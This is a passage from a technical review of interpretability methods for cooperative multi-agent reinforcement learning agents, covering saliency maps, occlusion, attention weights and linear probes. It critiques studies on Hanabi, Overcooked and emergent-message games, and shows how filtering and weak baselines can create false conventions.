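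Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a well-known claim was that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall of bricks. The tunnel is bright on saliency maps, which seems to support this claim. If the agent were aiming at tunnels, the brightness should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. It didn't do so reliably, and the tunnel's brightness depended heavily on its position.

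In saliency maps of agents playing Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues altered the score display in four ways, such as by fixing it or setting it to random numbers. The agents did worse by differing amounts, but the saliency of the score hardly changed, so the maps alone could not show which alterations did the most harm. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but can't establish explanations.

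They also recommended that each claim state what is salient, what the agent has learned, and what it does as a result. For the invented Hanabi rule, the red hint is salient, the agent has learned that red marks its second card as playable, and it plays that card. Stated this way, the claim is easy to test. If the analyst moves the red card from fourth position to fifth and nothing else relevant changes, the agent should still play its second card.

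That study looked only at agents without memory, and its results are now several years old. More recent work has had some success with saliency by averaging it over whole objects and checking it against behaviour. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) compared four learning algorithms on Breakout, with ten agents each. The DQN and QR-DQN agents had about 60 per cent of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for the A2C and PPO agents. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their score at some stages of training, while the others were largely unaffected. Changing the score display or the wall had no measurable effect on any agent. Three other saliency methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks.

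This is better evidence than a single saliency map because the saliency scores matched a difference in behaviour that the researchers measured separately. It helps show which objects influence an agent's response, but not how the agent interprets them.

Attribution methods also still lack a standard test case with a known right answer. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the Atari console so that gradients can pass through every operation, and checked that their version matched a reference emulator on 64 games. Researchers could use it to test whether attribution methods recover a known mechanism, although Maier and colleagues have not yet ranked methods this way. Because that mechanism belongs to the console, a method that recovers it might still fail on a trained agent.

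### Messages that received no credit

Meli and colleagues applied integrated gradients to messages that agents invented themselves, which few others have done. Three simulated robots had to reach three targets without colliding. Each robot sent the others a message of two numbers, and training shaped both the messages and the movements.

Integrated gradients attributed the robots' actions mostly to a robot's own velocity and the position of one target, with no significant contribution from the messages. Meli and colleagues then applied causal discovery, which looks for statistical dependence between variables over time after accounting for other variables. It linked each of two robots' messages to the other robot's position and velocity. They conclude that the messages had a hidden effect on behaviour, helping robots with nearby targets avoid each other.

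The two results are hard to reconcile. A message can change another robot's position only by changing its actions, so if messages affected movement, they must have affected some actions. Perhaps the effect was small at each step but built up, or occurred only in near-collisions that were rare in the data. The baseline may also have been close to an ordinary message. Or causal discovery may have picked up a non-causal dependence, since it used records of play in which nobody altered a message. Replacing messages in the trained team and watching for collisions would help settle the matter.

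### Attention in role-based teams

Hong (2026), in *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL*, applied several of these measures to one set of cooperative agents. The agents fought in teams of three in a version of the game StarCraft II. Each agent had a fixed role: Strike did damage from a distance, Vanguard held the front line, and Support helped the others. Hong compared five conditions, with five seeds each.

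| Condition | Network | Role labels | Policy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attention, with an extra layer relating teammates to one another | Yes | One per role | 79.4% |
| 2 | Attention, without the extra layer | Yes | One per role | 65.6% |
| 3 | Plain network | Yes | One per role | 48.0% |
| 4 | Same as condition 1 | No | Shared | 65.4% |
| 5 | Plain network | No | One per role | 46.4% |

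An attention layer gives each teammate a weight that determines how much of that teammate's information the layer passes on. Averaging the weights by role gives a table of how much each role draws on each of the others. The plain network has no such weights, so Hong estimated a similar table from the gradients of the network's largest logit. The spread of the entries was 0.246 for the attention network (condition 1) and 0.055 for the plain network (condition 3), which Hong interprets as a much more concentrated pattern in the attention network.

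The published table casts doubt on that interpretation. Its six entries between different roles have a standard deviation of only 0.087. Including the three zeros on the diagonal, which are there because no agent attends to itself, raises the standard deviation to exactly 0.246. With those zeros included, even an agent that divided its attention equally between its two teammates would score 0.236.

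Because attention weights and gradients are not directly comparable, Hong also used occlusion, replacing each teammate's information with zeros and measuring the resulting KL divergence. In condition 1, the results closely matched the attention weights, with a correlation of 0.976 after scaling each row of the table to the same total. Without scaling, the correlation was 0.655, so attention was a weaker guide to the size of a teammate's effect. Zeros on the table's diagonal may also have raised the higher figure. If Hong included them, two tables with equally mild but unrelated preferences would still correlate at about 0.92.

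Zeros are also a questionable baseline for occlusion. When Hong replaced the zeros in the empty teammate slots of the plain network's input with other values, the network's policy shifted by a KL divergence of up to 0.136. An occlusion score for such a network therefore partly reflects how the network handles the filler.

Hong had predicted that Strike would attend mainly to Support, but in the first three seeds it favoured Vanguard. With five seeds the preference switched to Support, and Hong now describes the earlier finding as an artefact of the small sample. This reversal is the most useful result for other analysts, though the evidence for the new preference is also weak. Strike's average weights were 0.527 for Support and 0.473 for Vanguard, with a standard deviation of 0.072 between seeds. Four of the five runs favoured Support, but at least four of five fair coin tosses would land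 on the same side 37.5 per cent of the time.

More seeds help establish what a training method tends to produce, but if the runs settled on different conventions, their average may not describe any actual team. This may well have happened here, because Vanguard's and Support's weights varied much more between seeds than Strike's. An analyst who wants to know a particular team's convention should report each run separately.

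### Redesigning agents or explaining them as they are

Hong uses these results to argue for architectures that expose coordination. In a plain network, how much each teammate matters to an agent, given the agent's role, is hard to extract because it depends on products of many weights. If the role labels enter the attention layer on both sides, each attention weight depends directly on a pair of roles, and the analyst can read the pattern from a table. Hong adds that saliency applied afterwards to a plain network can't separate the effects of position from those of role. This claim seems too strong, because Hong compared the two in condition 3 and found that gradients for spatial inputs were 2.3 to 5.8 times as large as those for role labels.

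Poupart and colleagues argue instead that researchers should explain trained policies as they are, because many agents already exist and would be impractical to rebuild. They add that designs meant to be interpretable are hard to scale, often reduce performance, and can fail to capture behaviour that emerges in training. Hong's attention agents won more often than the plain ones in teams of three, so such designs don't always reduce performance. But someone had to supply the role labels, and a table of roles can only show patterns between the roles its designer chose. It would not show a rule like the finesse, which depends on the position of a card that nobody gave a hint about.

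Kailas and colleagues keep an existing attention-based design but add a term to the training objective that rewards agents for concentrating their attention on fewer teammates. In three tasks, with teams of three to five agents, this change made the attention weights the best of the explanations they compared, with little effect on performance.

Either change could make the convention easier to see but also alter it. In Hong's condition 2, which lacked only the extra layer, Strike attended mainly to Vanguard in four of the five runs, with an average weight of 0.751, whereas in condition 1 its attention leaned towards Support. An analyst who rebuilds an agent to make its convention readable may therefore find a different convention from the original agent's.

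## Decoding a convention's content from the hidden state

Occlusion can show that a colour hint changed what a level-5 agent did next, but not what the agent's memory holds about the card afterwards. A probe can test for that. Training the probe is easy, and most of the work is choosing the label and ruling out other reasons for a high score.

### Recording and labelling

Over a few thousand games, the analyst saves the receiver's hidden state, usually after the network has processed a hint and before the receiver acts. Labelling the saved states takes almost no work in a simulator, which stores the cards that the receiver can't see. In *Learned Belief Search*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) used such labels to train a network that predicts a Hanabi player's own hand from everything the player has observed. Their network has its own encoder for these observations, so it isn't a probe of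 the agent's hidden state, but a probe can use the same labels. They also kept the agent's policy fixed while collecting games, which is necessary for probing too because further training could change how the agent encodes a card.

The analyst also has to know which inputs reach the recurrent layers. In Hu and colleagues' agents, those layers receive only public information, and a feedforward part of the network adds the partner's cards. If a rule's meaning depended on the partner's hand, a probe on the recurrent layers alone would miss it.

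A linear probe turns the hidden state h into a probability for each possible label y:

p(y | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

A is a matrix with one row of weights per label, and b holds one constant per label. For a yes-or-no label this reduces to

p(playable | h) = σ(w · h + b)

which is a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. The recurrent agents of Bard and colleagues have two layers of 256 units, so w would have 512 weights. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels more probable and leaves the agent's own weights alone.

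The test set should come from different games than the training set. A card can stay in a hand for many turns, and hidden states on neighbouring turns tend to be similar. If the analyst splits the data by time step, near-copies of the same state, often with the same label, end up in both sets, and the probe can score well by recognising the game.

The meaning of a good probe score depends on the label. If the analyst labels each state by whether the last hint was red, a successful probe shows only that the network still retains a recent input. Labelling states by the receiver's next action has a similar fault, because the probe then recovers the output. To find a convention's content, the analyst needs a label for something the input doesn't explicitly include, such as "this card is playable". The label has to describe the card at the time the state was recorded, since a card can become playable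 or useless as the stacks grow.

Probes for rival labels are also worth training. For example, "your second card is playable" and "your second card is a 1" agree while the stacks are empty but can differ later in the game, so the analyst can compare the two probes at moments when the labels disagree.

### An example at even odds

Take the invented rule that a red hint means "play your second card". Suppose the analyst collects 1,000 moments just after a hint, chosen so that the literal observer gives the second card a 50 per cent chance of being playable. The card is playable in 500 of them.

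| Hint | Second card playable | Second card not playable |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 450 | 50 |
| Any other | 50 | 450 |

A probe given only the literal information can't separate the playable cards from the rest, so it scores 50 per cent. If a probe on the hidden state gets 900 of the 1,000 right, its accuracy is 40 percentage points higher. Uncertainty falls from 1 bit at even odds to 0.47 bits at odds of nine to one, so the hidden state adds about 0.53 bits of information.

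The sample has to include hints other than red. If the analyst had used only red hints, 450 of the 500 cards would have been playable, and a probe that ignored the hidden state and always predicted "playable" would have scored 90 per cent. Real data can have the same imbalance. When level-5 agents play a card straight after a colour hint about it, 99.2 per cent of those plays succeed, so a dataset of such plays has almost no negative examples.

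Only an intervention can show whether the receiver uses the information. A score of 90 per cent isn't enough, because a receiver that had learned to ignore red hints could carry the same 0.53 bits in its memory and discard its second card anyway.

The probe's accuracy also doesn't show that the receiver has worked out what red means. In the table, whether the hint was red also correctly predicts whether the second card is playable in 900 of the 1,000 cases. This pattern comes from the sender's habits, and a probe trained on these labels can learn it even if the receiver's network stores only the hint's colour.

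Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) prove in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a language model's representation of a sentence can't contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. By the same reasoning, all the information a hidden state holds about an unseen card came from the history of play. The network can keep that information, lose it or make it easier to extract, and an analyst can at best use a probe to find out which of these happened.

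To test whether the hidden state records what a red hint implies or only its colour, the analyst could train the probe only on second cards that literal hints have already shown to be playable or unplayable. Red hints would be equally common in both groups, so the probe could not learn from them that red means playable. The analyst would then apply the probe, without retraining, to the 1,000 moments in the table. If it still scored near 90 per cent, the red hint must have changed the hidden state in much the same way as literal proof that the card is playable. A low score would be less informative, because the network might store proven and implied playability differently. None of the studies discussed below ran this test.

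### Giving the probe the literal record

Exact matching at 50 per cent throws away most of the data. The alternative is to keep every moment and let the probe see the literal information alongside the hidden state. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) supplies a simple version of that information for Hanabi, called the V0 belief:

B⁰(f) ∝ C(f) × HM(f)

C(f) is the number of copies of card f still unaccounted for, and HM(f) is 1 if the hints about this position in the hand allow f and 0 if they rule it out. This belief treats each card separately, so it misses what a hint about one card implies about another. It also leaves out the partner's hand, which the receiver can see. Any literal information missing from the baseline will look like convention, so the literal observer is the safer choice.

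With a baseline B in place, the obvious step is to subtract its score from the score of the hidden state. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, explain why this can mislead and propose a different comparison:

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

Perf is a probe's performance on unseen data. The first probe receives the baseline and the hidden state, and the second receives the baseline with zeros in place of the hidden state. The comparison therefore measures what the hidden state adds to the baseline, without penalizing the hidden state for lacking information the baseline already contains.

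Subtracting the record probe's accuracy from the memory probe's can mislead for Hanabi agents, whose memory doesn't need to store the literal record. In a hypothetical set of 100 cards, half are playable. The literal record shows whether 80 of the cards are playable, and a convention shows it for the other 20. A probe on the record gets the 80 right and guesses half of the other 20 correctly, for 90 per cent accuracy. If the memory holds only the conventional content, a probe on it gets 20 right and guesses half of the remaining 80 correctly, for 60 per cent. Subtraction therefore gives −30 points, even though the memory adds information. A probe given both sources gets all 100 right, so the conditional comparison, which measures what the memory adds to the record, gives +10.

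Hewitt and colleagues found a milder version of this effect when they probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech. Subtracting a baseline built from the individual words gave 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. The conditional method gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss between layers was information available from the words alone.

### Untrained networks, raw inputs and shuffled labels

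An untrained network can be a strong baseline for a probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained a linear probe to predict parts of speech from the language model GPT-2. The probe scored 89.56 per cent on the trained model and 38.84 per cent on a copy with random weights. Always guessing the most common tag would have scored 12.58 per cent. Random weights scramble the input without destroying it, so the probe can still recover some of it. A recurrent network with random weights will likewise retain some information about recent hints.

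The untrained copy should have the same architecture as the agent and observe the same recorded games. If it played its own games, its partner would hint at random, and the data would not contain the convention. An agent from another training run, shown the same games, is a useful second comparison because it has learned to play Hanabi but may not share the convention.

A probe on the raw observation tests whether the agent's memory contributes anything. If the hint arrived on the latest turn, the raw observation contains it, and a linear probe can learn the sender's code directly. For older hints, the fair comparison is with a probe that sees the same past observations as the agent. If a probe on the hidden state is more accurate than this one, the agent has put the information into a more accessible form.

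Training a probe on shuffled labels checks the procedure itself, since the probe should then score at chance. However, if the analyst shuffles each label independently, even a probe that recognises individual games will fall to chance, which hides any fault in the split between training and test sets. Exchanging labels between whole games keeps the labels of neighbouring moments alike, so a score above chance then points to leakage between the two sets.

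### Control tasks and their critics

A powerful enough probe can learn a task from any representation that preserves the input. To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses a control task in which each word has a fixed random label. A language model would not have learned to encode these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

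They tested probes on ELMo with 45 part-of-speech tags. "One hidden layer" means a small neural network in place of the weighted sum.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate, but the larger one could have done nearly as well on random labels. On a second task, predicting which word in a sentence each word depends on, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0) than on the real one (92.3). Dropout, a popular way to stop networks from memorising, didn't reliably help.

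Control tasks remain in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one by mapping each distinct word to a random tag. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends selectivity as a check on probe accuracy.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly, even though memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. They propose using the most accurate probe available and comparing representations instead. In their own tests, a strong probe extracted more information about parts of speech from the language model BERT than from simple word vectors in only five of eleven languages.

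Li and colleagues found that accuracy on the control task depends on the network underneath, which it shouldn't if only the probe could learn the random labels. When they replaced trained GPT-2 with the random copy, the linear probe's control accuracy fell from 48.75 to 35.76 per cent. The accuracy of a method that prompts the model instead of using a separate probe fell from 74.48 to 7.66 per cent. Control accuracy therefore partly measures how easily a probe can identify the input from the network. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids tuning probes for selectivity by counting the bits needed to describe both the labels and the probe, so memorising makes the description longer.

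The objection that a probe can memorise its task is stronger for conventions, because a convention is an arbitrary pairing of signals with meanings. A control task for Hanabi might give each of the ten possible hints a random label. If the hidden state keeps the last hint in an easily readable form, even a linear probe can learn any such labelling perfectly, since it needs only one weight per hint. Restricting the probe's size does little to prevent this, because there are only ten hints to memorise, compared with tens of thousands of words in English. The control task is still worth running because it shows how much the probe could have learned by itself, but training the probe on one kind of evidence and testing it on another seems to be better protection against memorising. A linear probe remains a sensible default, because the agent's next layer could at least extract the same information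 with a weighted sum.

### Decoding a partner's speed in Overcooked

The closest experiments on cooperative agents decode facts about a partner rather than the content of a convention. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve soup in a shared kitchen. Partners differed in how often they could act on each of two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving. The main agent couldn't observe these speeds directly, but it could use an extra action to set its partner's job. The agent was a recurrent network with 128 memory units, trained only on reward from the game, with no separate incentive to model its partner.

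The researchers then paired the agent with 46 partners (24 according to their appendix) it had not trained with, in five kitchen layouts, and ran 20 episodes for each combination. They averaged the hidden states from the start of the episode up to a given time and trained linear probes on these averages to predict the partner's speed at each job.

At the first time step the probes did no better than ones trained on random numbers, as expected, because the agent had not yet seen its partner act. Accuracy then rose as the two worked together, reaching its highest level for the agent that had trained with varied partners and could assign their jobs. Accuracy was lowest for an agent that had trained with varied partners but couldn't assign jobs, below even an agent trained with only one partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents learn to model their partners when they can use the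 knowledge. They plot the accuracies without stating the numbers, and their "distance-aware" score isn't directly comparable with ordinary accuracy.

The rise from chance is good evidence that the memory gathers information about the partner during an episode. It is less clear whether the memory holds a general representation of speed. For each partner, 16 of the 20 episodes went into the training set and 4 into the test set, so every partner in the test set also appeared in training. With a few dozen partners and 128 memory units, a linear probe might learn to identify each partner and match it to a speed. Testing the probe on partners left out of training would check for this, and so would a control task that gave each partner a random speed. The random-number baseline is also weak, because an untrained network that passed on the partner's recent movements would probably beat it.

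Job assignment also complicates the comparison between agents. An agent that assigns jobs tends to give its partner the job that suits the partner, so a probe may recover the partner's speed from the assignment encoded in the agent's hidden state. This signal is absent in agents that don't assign jobs.

A partner's speed is a trait rather than a convention, because the experimenters fixed it and the two cooks could not have settled on a different speed by agreement. A convention in the same kitchen might be that a cook who waits beside the pot is asking for a dish. To decode it, the analyst would label hidden states by whether a dish is being requested, and check that waiting means something different among cooks from other training runs.

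### A gridworld probe that did not carry over

*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a 2026 blog post, describes a smaller attempt on a 9-by-7 grid. Two agents start at the bottom and head for goals at the top, each through one of three narrow corridors, and pay a penalty if they collide. Neither is given the other's goal. A linear probe on one agent's memory predicted which corridor the partner would choose with a macro F1 score of 0.344 at the start and 0.903 by the fifth step. Guessing would score about a third.

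By then the partner has had time to walk towards its corridor, so its position may largely reveal which corridor it chose. The post reports no probe on the raw grid, which would have shown how much information the memory added. Pushing the agent's memory along the probe's direction shifted the agent's next action slightly but left its longer-run behaviour unchanged. The post suggests that the policy doesn't use the direction that best predicts the partner's corridor.

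The method did not extend to Overcooked. The gridworld agent's memory kept the shape of the grid, so the experimenter could probe particular squares. The ready-made Overcooked agents compressed a 5 by 5 kitchen into 64 numbers before passing it to the memory. Injecting the probe's direction for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, but the experimenter couldn't tell which dish the change concerned, where it was or who held it.

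This seems to be a problem with spatial labels more than with flat memories, since Mon-Williams and colleagues got results from a flat memory by decoding a property that has no location. It is less of a problem in Hanabi, where labels belong to positions in a hand and the analyst can train one probe for each position.

The post also warns that an apparent representation of the partner's intent could be an artefact of the two agents sharing one set of weights. Many self-play agents share weights. Pairing the agent with a partner from a different training run would reduce this concern, but it might break the convention under study.

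### Separate beliefs about separate agents

Decoding can be much cleaner when the analyst knows exactly what an ideal observer would believe. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences that two simple automata produced by reacting to each other. Each automaton had a hidden memory state and fixed probabilities for what it would emit next. An observer who knows those probabilities can work out a belief about each automaton, meaning a probability for every state it might be in.

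They prove that if the two beliefs start out independent, they stay independent as the observer sees more of the sequence. A network can therefore store one belief per agent instead of a probability for every combination of states. In a version where N automata pass symbols along as in the game of telephone, the combined belief takes up to 9ᴺ − 1 numbers, while the separate beliefs take 8N. For three automata, that is up to 728 numbers compared with 24.

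The transformers stored the beliefs separately. Linear probes recovered each automaton's belief from its own subspace, a set of directions in the network's activity, and explained at least 99.2 per cent of the variation on unseen sequences. When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced one belief with one from a different sequence, the predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to what the new belief implied. Such edits did not work well for some of the other processes they tried.

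The study contains no conventions, because these transformers only observed a sequence and the automata had nothing to coordinate. The separation also depended on the transformers seeing every output. When another experiment hid one automaton's outputs, the ideal belief grew from 8 dimensions to about 22, because the two automata's states became entangled. Hanabi players never see their own cards, which influence their partner's moves, so their beliefs may not separate as neatly.

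The study suggests a better target than a true-or-false label. A receiver can be right to consider a card 70 per cent likely to be playable even if it turns out not to be, but a probe trained on the card's true status counts that as an error. Hu and colleagues' hand-predicting network could supply probabilities as targets instead, since it trains on the agents' real games and so learns what their hints conventionally mean. Subtracting the literal observer's probability that a card is playable from the network's would estimate how much the convention adds at that moment, and the analyst could check whether the hidden state tracks the difference. The estimate holds only for partners who keep to the policy that generated the training games, so each pair of agents would need its own predictor.

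## Using attribution to choose which moments to decode

A probe can miss a convention that agents rarely use. Suppose a message reveals a yes-or-no fact at 5 per cent of time steps and is unrelated to it at the rest, with both answers equally common throughout. A probe that learns the code perfectly is right at all of those steps but at only half of the others. Its overall accuracy is 52.5 per cent, which an analyst could easily dismiss as chance.

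A simple remedy is to use occlusion, an attribution method, to measure how sensitive the receiver is to the signal at each time step, then train the probe only on steps where that sensitivity exceeds a threshold.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that pooling all time steps can hide a strong link between symbols and actions. Its agents collected apples and earned extra reward for sending symbols that changed what others did. Over all time steps, a speaker's symbol was only weakly related to the listener's next action. The link was strong only at steps where influence was at least average, and an agent's influence rose above its own average at fewer than 10 per cent of steps. This result partly follows from the definition of influence, which measures how strongly the listener's action depends on the symbol. But a symbol can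 have high influence without prompting the same action each time, so the result is still some evidence of a stable code.

### Two games that sometimes need messages

*Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments* (Wolff, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) combined saliency, message replacement and probes on one set of agents. In its Multi-Agent Pong, two players who can't see each other have to stop two balls. A player gains a point for catching a ball, but if either player misses, both players lose a point and the episode ends. In Collectors, two agents who also can't see each other move around a plane and pick up targets before each target's countdown expires, with the same rewards and penalty. In both games an agent can often manage alone, so messages matter only some of the time.

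Each agent sent a message at every step, and its partner received it one step later. Messages contained one to three tokens from a vocabulary of three in Pong, and one to four tokens from a vocabulary of four in Collectors. Both agents used the same network, which had no memory. Messages helped in Pong, where teams with them passed a reward of 100 and teams without them levelled off at about 25.

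To see when the agents began to use messages, Wolff and colleagues measured gradient saliency at regular intervals during training. Each time, they took 10,000 consecutive steps, scaled the saliency values at each step to run from 0 to 1, and counted the steps where any part of the message scored above 0.8. The count rose roughly in line with performance, so it offered a way to follow training with little computation. The match was less clear for longer messages, which have more inputs that could pass the threshold through noise. Saliency was a poor way to choose individual steps to decode, because after scaling, a message can score highly at a step where no input has much effect.

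To measure sensitivity at each step, the researchers replaced the received message with the alternatives and recorded the largest KL divergence between the original action probabilities and the new ones. They counted a step as high-sensitivity if this exceeded 0.02. That is a low threshold, since a shift from 50:50 to 60:40 between two actions already gives a divergence just over 0.02. Sensitivity came in spikes during Pong episodes, and more often in Collectors.

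### The noise test

Wolff and colleagues then checked the filter by replacing messages with noise at different steps. The table gives the average episode length, which is longer when the agents play well.

| Game and message length | No noise | Noise at low-sensitivity steps | Noise at high-sensitivity steps | Noise at all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 1 token | 844.0 | 803.1 | 443.9 | 460.4 |
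| Pong, 2 tokens | 814.9 | 809.6 | 438.8 | 427.4 |
| Pong, 3 tokens | 876.3 | 845.9 | 379.3 | 436.7 |
| Collectors, 1 token | 231.1 | 256.4 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Collectors, 2 tokens | 187.0 | 180.5 | 55.0 | 52.8 |
| Collectors, 3 tokens | 144.7 | 150.6 | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| Collectors, 4 tokens | 99.4 | 84.9 | 83.4 | 76.2 |

In most rows, noise at high-sensitivity steps does about as much damage as noise everywhere, and noise at the other steps does little. The filter therefore seems to catch most of the steps where messages matter. It fails for four-token messages in Collectors, where noise does similar damage in either group of steps, but those agents had less to lose because they depended less on messages. (The figures come from the paper's tables. For one-token Collectors its text gives a drop from 272.7 to 38.2 instead.)

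The table gives no measure of spread, so small differences are hard to interpret. One-token Collectors agents did better with noise at low-sensitivity steps than with none, and three-token Pong agents did worse with noise at some steps than at all of them. Both results are probably due to chance, so the drop from 844 to 803 may be too.

The table also omits how many steps passed the threshold. If most of them did, noise at those steps would do nearly as much harm as noise at every step. Adding noise to an equal number of randomly chosen steps would show whether the filter does better than chance.

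### What the probes found

Wolff and colleagues recorded 300,000 steps, kept the high-sensitivity ones and tested one hypothesis for each game. In Pong, they guessed that the messages reveal which agent is higher on the screen. In Collectors, they guessed that the messages concern which agent will take which target, so they labelled each step with the target each agent was moving towards five steps later.

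In Pong, probes given only the two agents' messages were 68 to 72 per cent accurate. Probes given one agent's full observation, including the message it received, were 88 to 93 per cent accurate. For one-token messages in Collectors, the accuracies were about 79 and 95 per cent.

The higher figures may be due in large part to the environment. As Wolff and colleagues point out, an agent close to one ball can guess that its partner is near the other. An agent's own position also helps it guess which of the two is higher. If both agents' heights were independent and evenly spread, an agent that assumed it was the higher one whenever it was in the top half would be right 75 per cent of the time, better than any of the Pong probes did from messages alone.

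Wolff and colleagues think this explanation is less likely at the steps they kept, because messages matter precisely when the environment is ambiguous. But an agent could be fairly sure that it is higher and still not know which ball its partner is chasing. The obvious comparison would be a probe on the same observation with the message blanked out, as in Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing.

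The probes were small neural networks with two hidden layers, not linear classifiers. This hardly matters for one-token messages, because two Pong agents can produce only nine combinations and a lookup table would work just as well. It matters more for the full observation, because a network could compute facts from it that the agent itself never computes. The probes read messages rather than hidden states, so they show what the senders conveyed but not how the receivers interpreted it.

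The researchers supplied the hypotheses. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) automate part of the search for hypotheses in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*. Their algorithm groups messages by an attribute of what the sender saw, such as shape, and looks for positions where the token is the same throughout a group. It then discards positions where the token is the same in every message. They tried it on a one-step game in which a listener has to pick out the speaker's image. The algorithm doesn't check whether the listener uses the patterns it finds. In a longer game, an analyst could run it on high-sensitivity steps to get candidate labels for a probe.

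### How filtering can create a code

Filtering steps by attribution can make a signal appear linked to a meaning when it is not. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) explains, in the context of epidemiology, that selecting cases by one variable can create or distort an association between two others that both influence it. Here, the signal and the situation can both influence whether a step passes the filter.

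Suppose a Hanabi player hints red or blue at random, so the colour carries no information about the receiver's second card. In 1,000 moments, each colour is hinted 500 times, and the card is playable in half of each 500. The receiver also has some literal evidence about whether the card is playable, which is correct 80 per cent of the time. It plays the card if the hint is red and the evidence suggests the card is playable, and discards it if the hint is blue and the evidence suggests it is not. Otherwise it acts as it would have without a hint.

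The analyst now keeps only the moments when the hint changed the receiver's action, compared with no hint:

| Hint | Second card playable | Second card not playable |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 200 | 50 |
| Blue | 50 | 200 |

A probe that reads only the colour is right on 400 of these 500 moments (80 per cent), so red appears to mean "playable". On all 1,000 moments, it would be right 50 per cent of the time. The apparent meaning comes entirely from the receiver's own evidence, which affected which moments the analyst kept.

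Wolff and colleagues compared each message with its alternatives, which avoids this particular mistake. If the evidence is favourable, changing red to blue stops the play and changing blue to red starts it, so the filter keeps the moment whichever hint the sender gave. The same goes for discards when the evidence is unfavourable, so all 1,000 moments pass the filter and the false code disappears.

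The filter still changes the mix of situations. Suppose each Pong agent's message reveals only whether it is in the top or bottom half of the screen. The messages then show which agent is higher only when the two are in opposite halves. If the agents are in opposite halves on half of the steps, a probe that predicts the higher agent from the messages scores 75 per cent. A filter that kept only those steps would raise this to 100 per cent, and one that kept only the other steps would lower it to 50, although the code is the same throughout. Accuracy on filtered steps is therefore a poor measure of how reliable a code is in the game as a whole.

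The choice of threshold can also add bias. Picking the threshold that gives the best probe accuracy has the same fault as scoring conventions on the plays that suggested them. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping". *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses* (Bowman, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in brain recordings, where researchers sometimes fit the time window for their analysis to features of the data they have already collected. The remedy is again to use separate games, choosing the threshold on one set and measuring probe accuracy on another.

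### Checking the discarded steps

The analyst can check the result by applying the trained probe, without retraining it, to the steps that fail the filter. If the probe is still accurate, the senders probably use the code all the time, and the receivers act on it only when they need to. If accuracy falls to chance, either the senders use the code only when it matters or the filter created the link that the probe learned.

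To tell these apart, the analyst can replace every message in the recorded situations with a random one and repeat the whole procedure, including the filter. Random messages contain no information about the label, so if the probe still does better on new data than always guessing the most common label, the filter is responsible. In the example with red and blue hints, this test would give the same 80 per cent as before, showing that the code is false.

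Wolff and colleagues conclude that their agents produce meaningful messages only in states where they have to coordinate. The noise test supports this for receivers, who can mostly do without messages in other states. It is weak evidence about senders, because the researchers report no probe accuracy for the discarded steps. A sender might constantly announce its position to a partner that usually ignores it. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that its agents did something similar, with speakers giving information about their own actions and listeners responding when it became relevant.

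### Choosing realistic replacements

Taking the largest effect over all alternatives can let a step pass because of a message the sender would never send there. Later studies pay more attention to this problem. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a simple signalling game in which the researchers swapped messages while holding the receiver's state fixed. They also checked that the messages they compared occur in similar states (common support) and found an overlap of 0.943.

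Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, studied language models that pass each other internal representations instead of text. They replaced each message with one that the same sender had produced for a different question. In one test on maths problems, adding the original messages lowered the receiver's accuracy by only 1.00 percentage point. Messages from a different question lowered it by 6.17 points, and restoring the right content raised it by 5.17 points. Comparing the original messages only with no message would not have separated these two effects.

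The receiver's output can also change a lot without matching the content of the new message. In an experiment from *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), replacing the fact in a message changed the receiver's answer in 89.4 per cent of cases, but the new answer matched the new fact in only 72.9 per cent. KL divergence would count all of these changes, which is another reason to record their direction too.

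### Agents with memory

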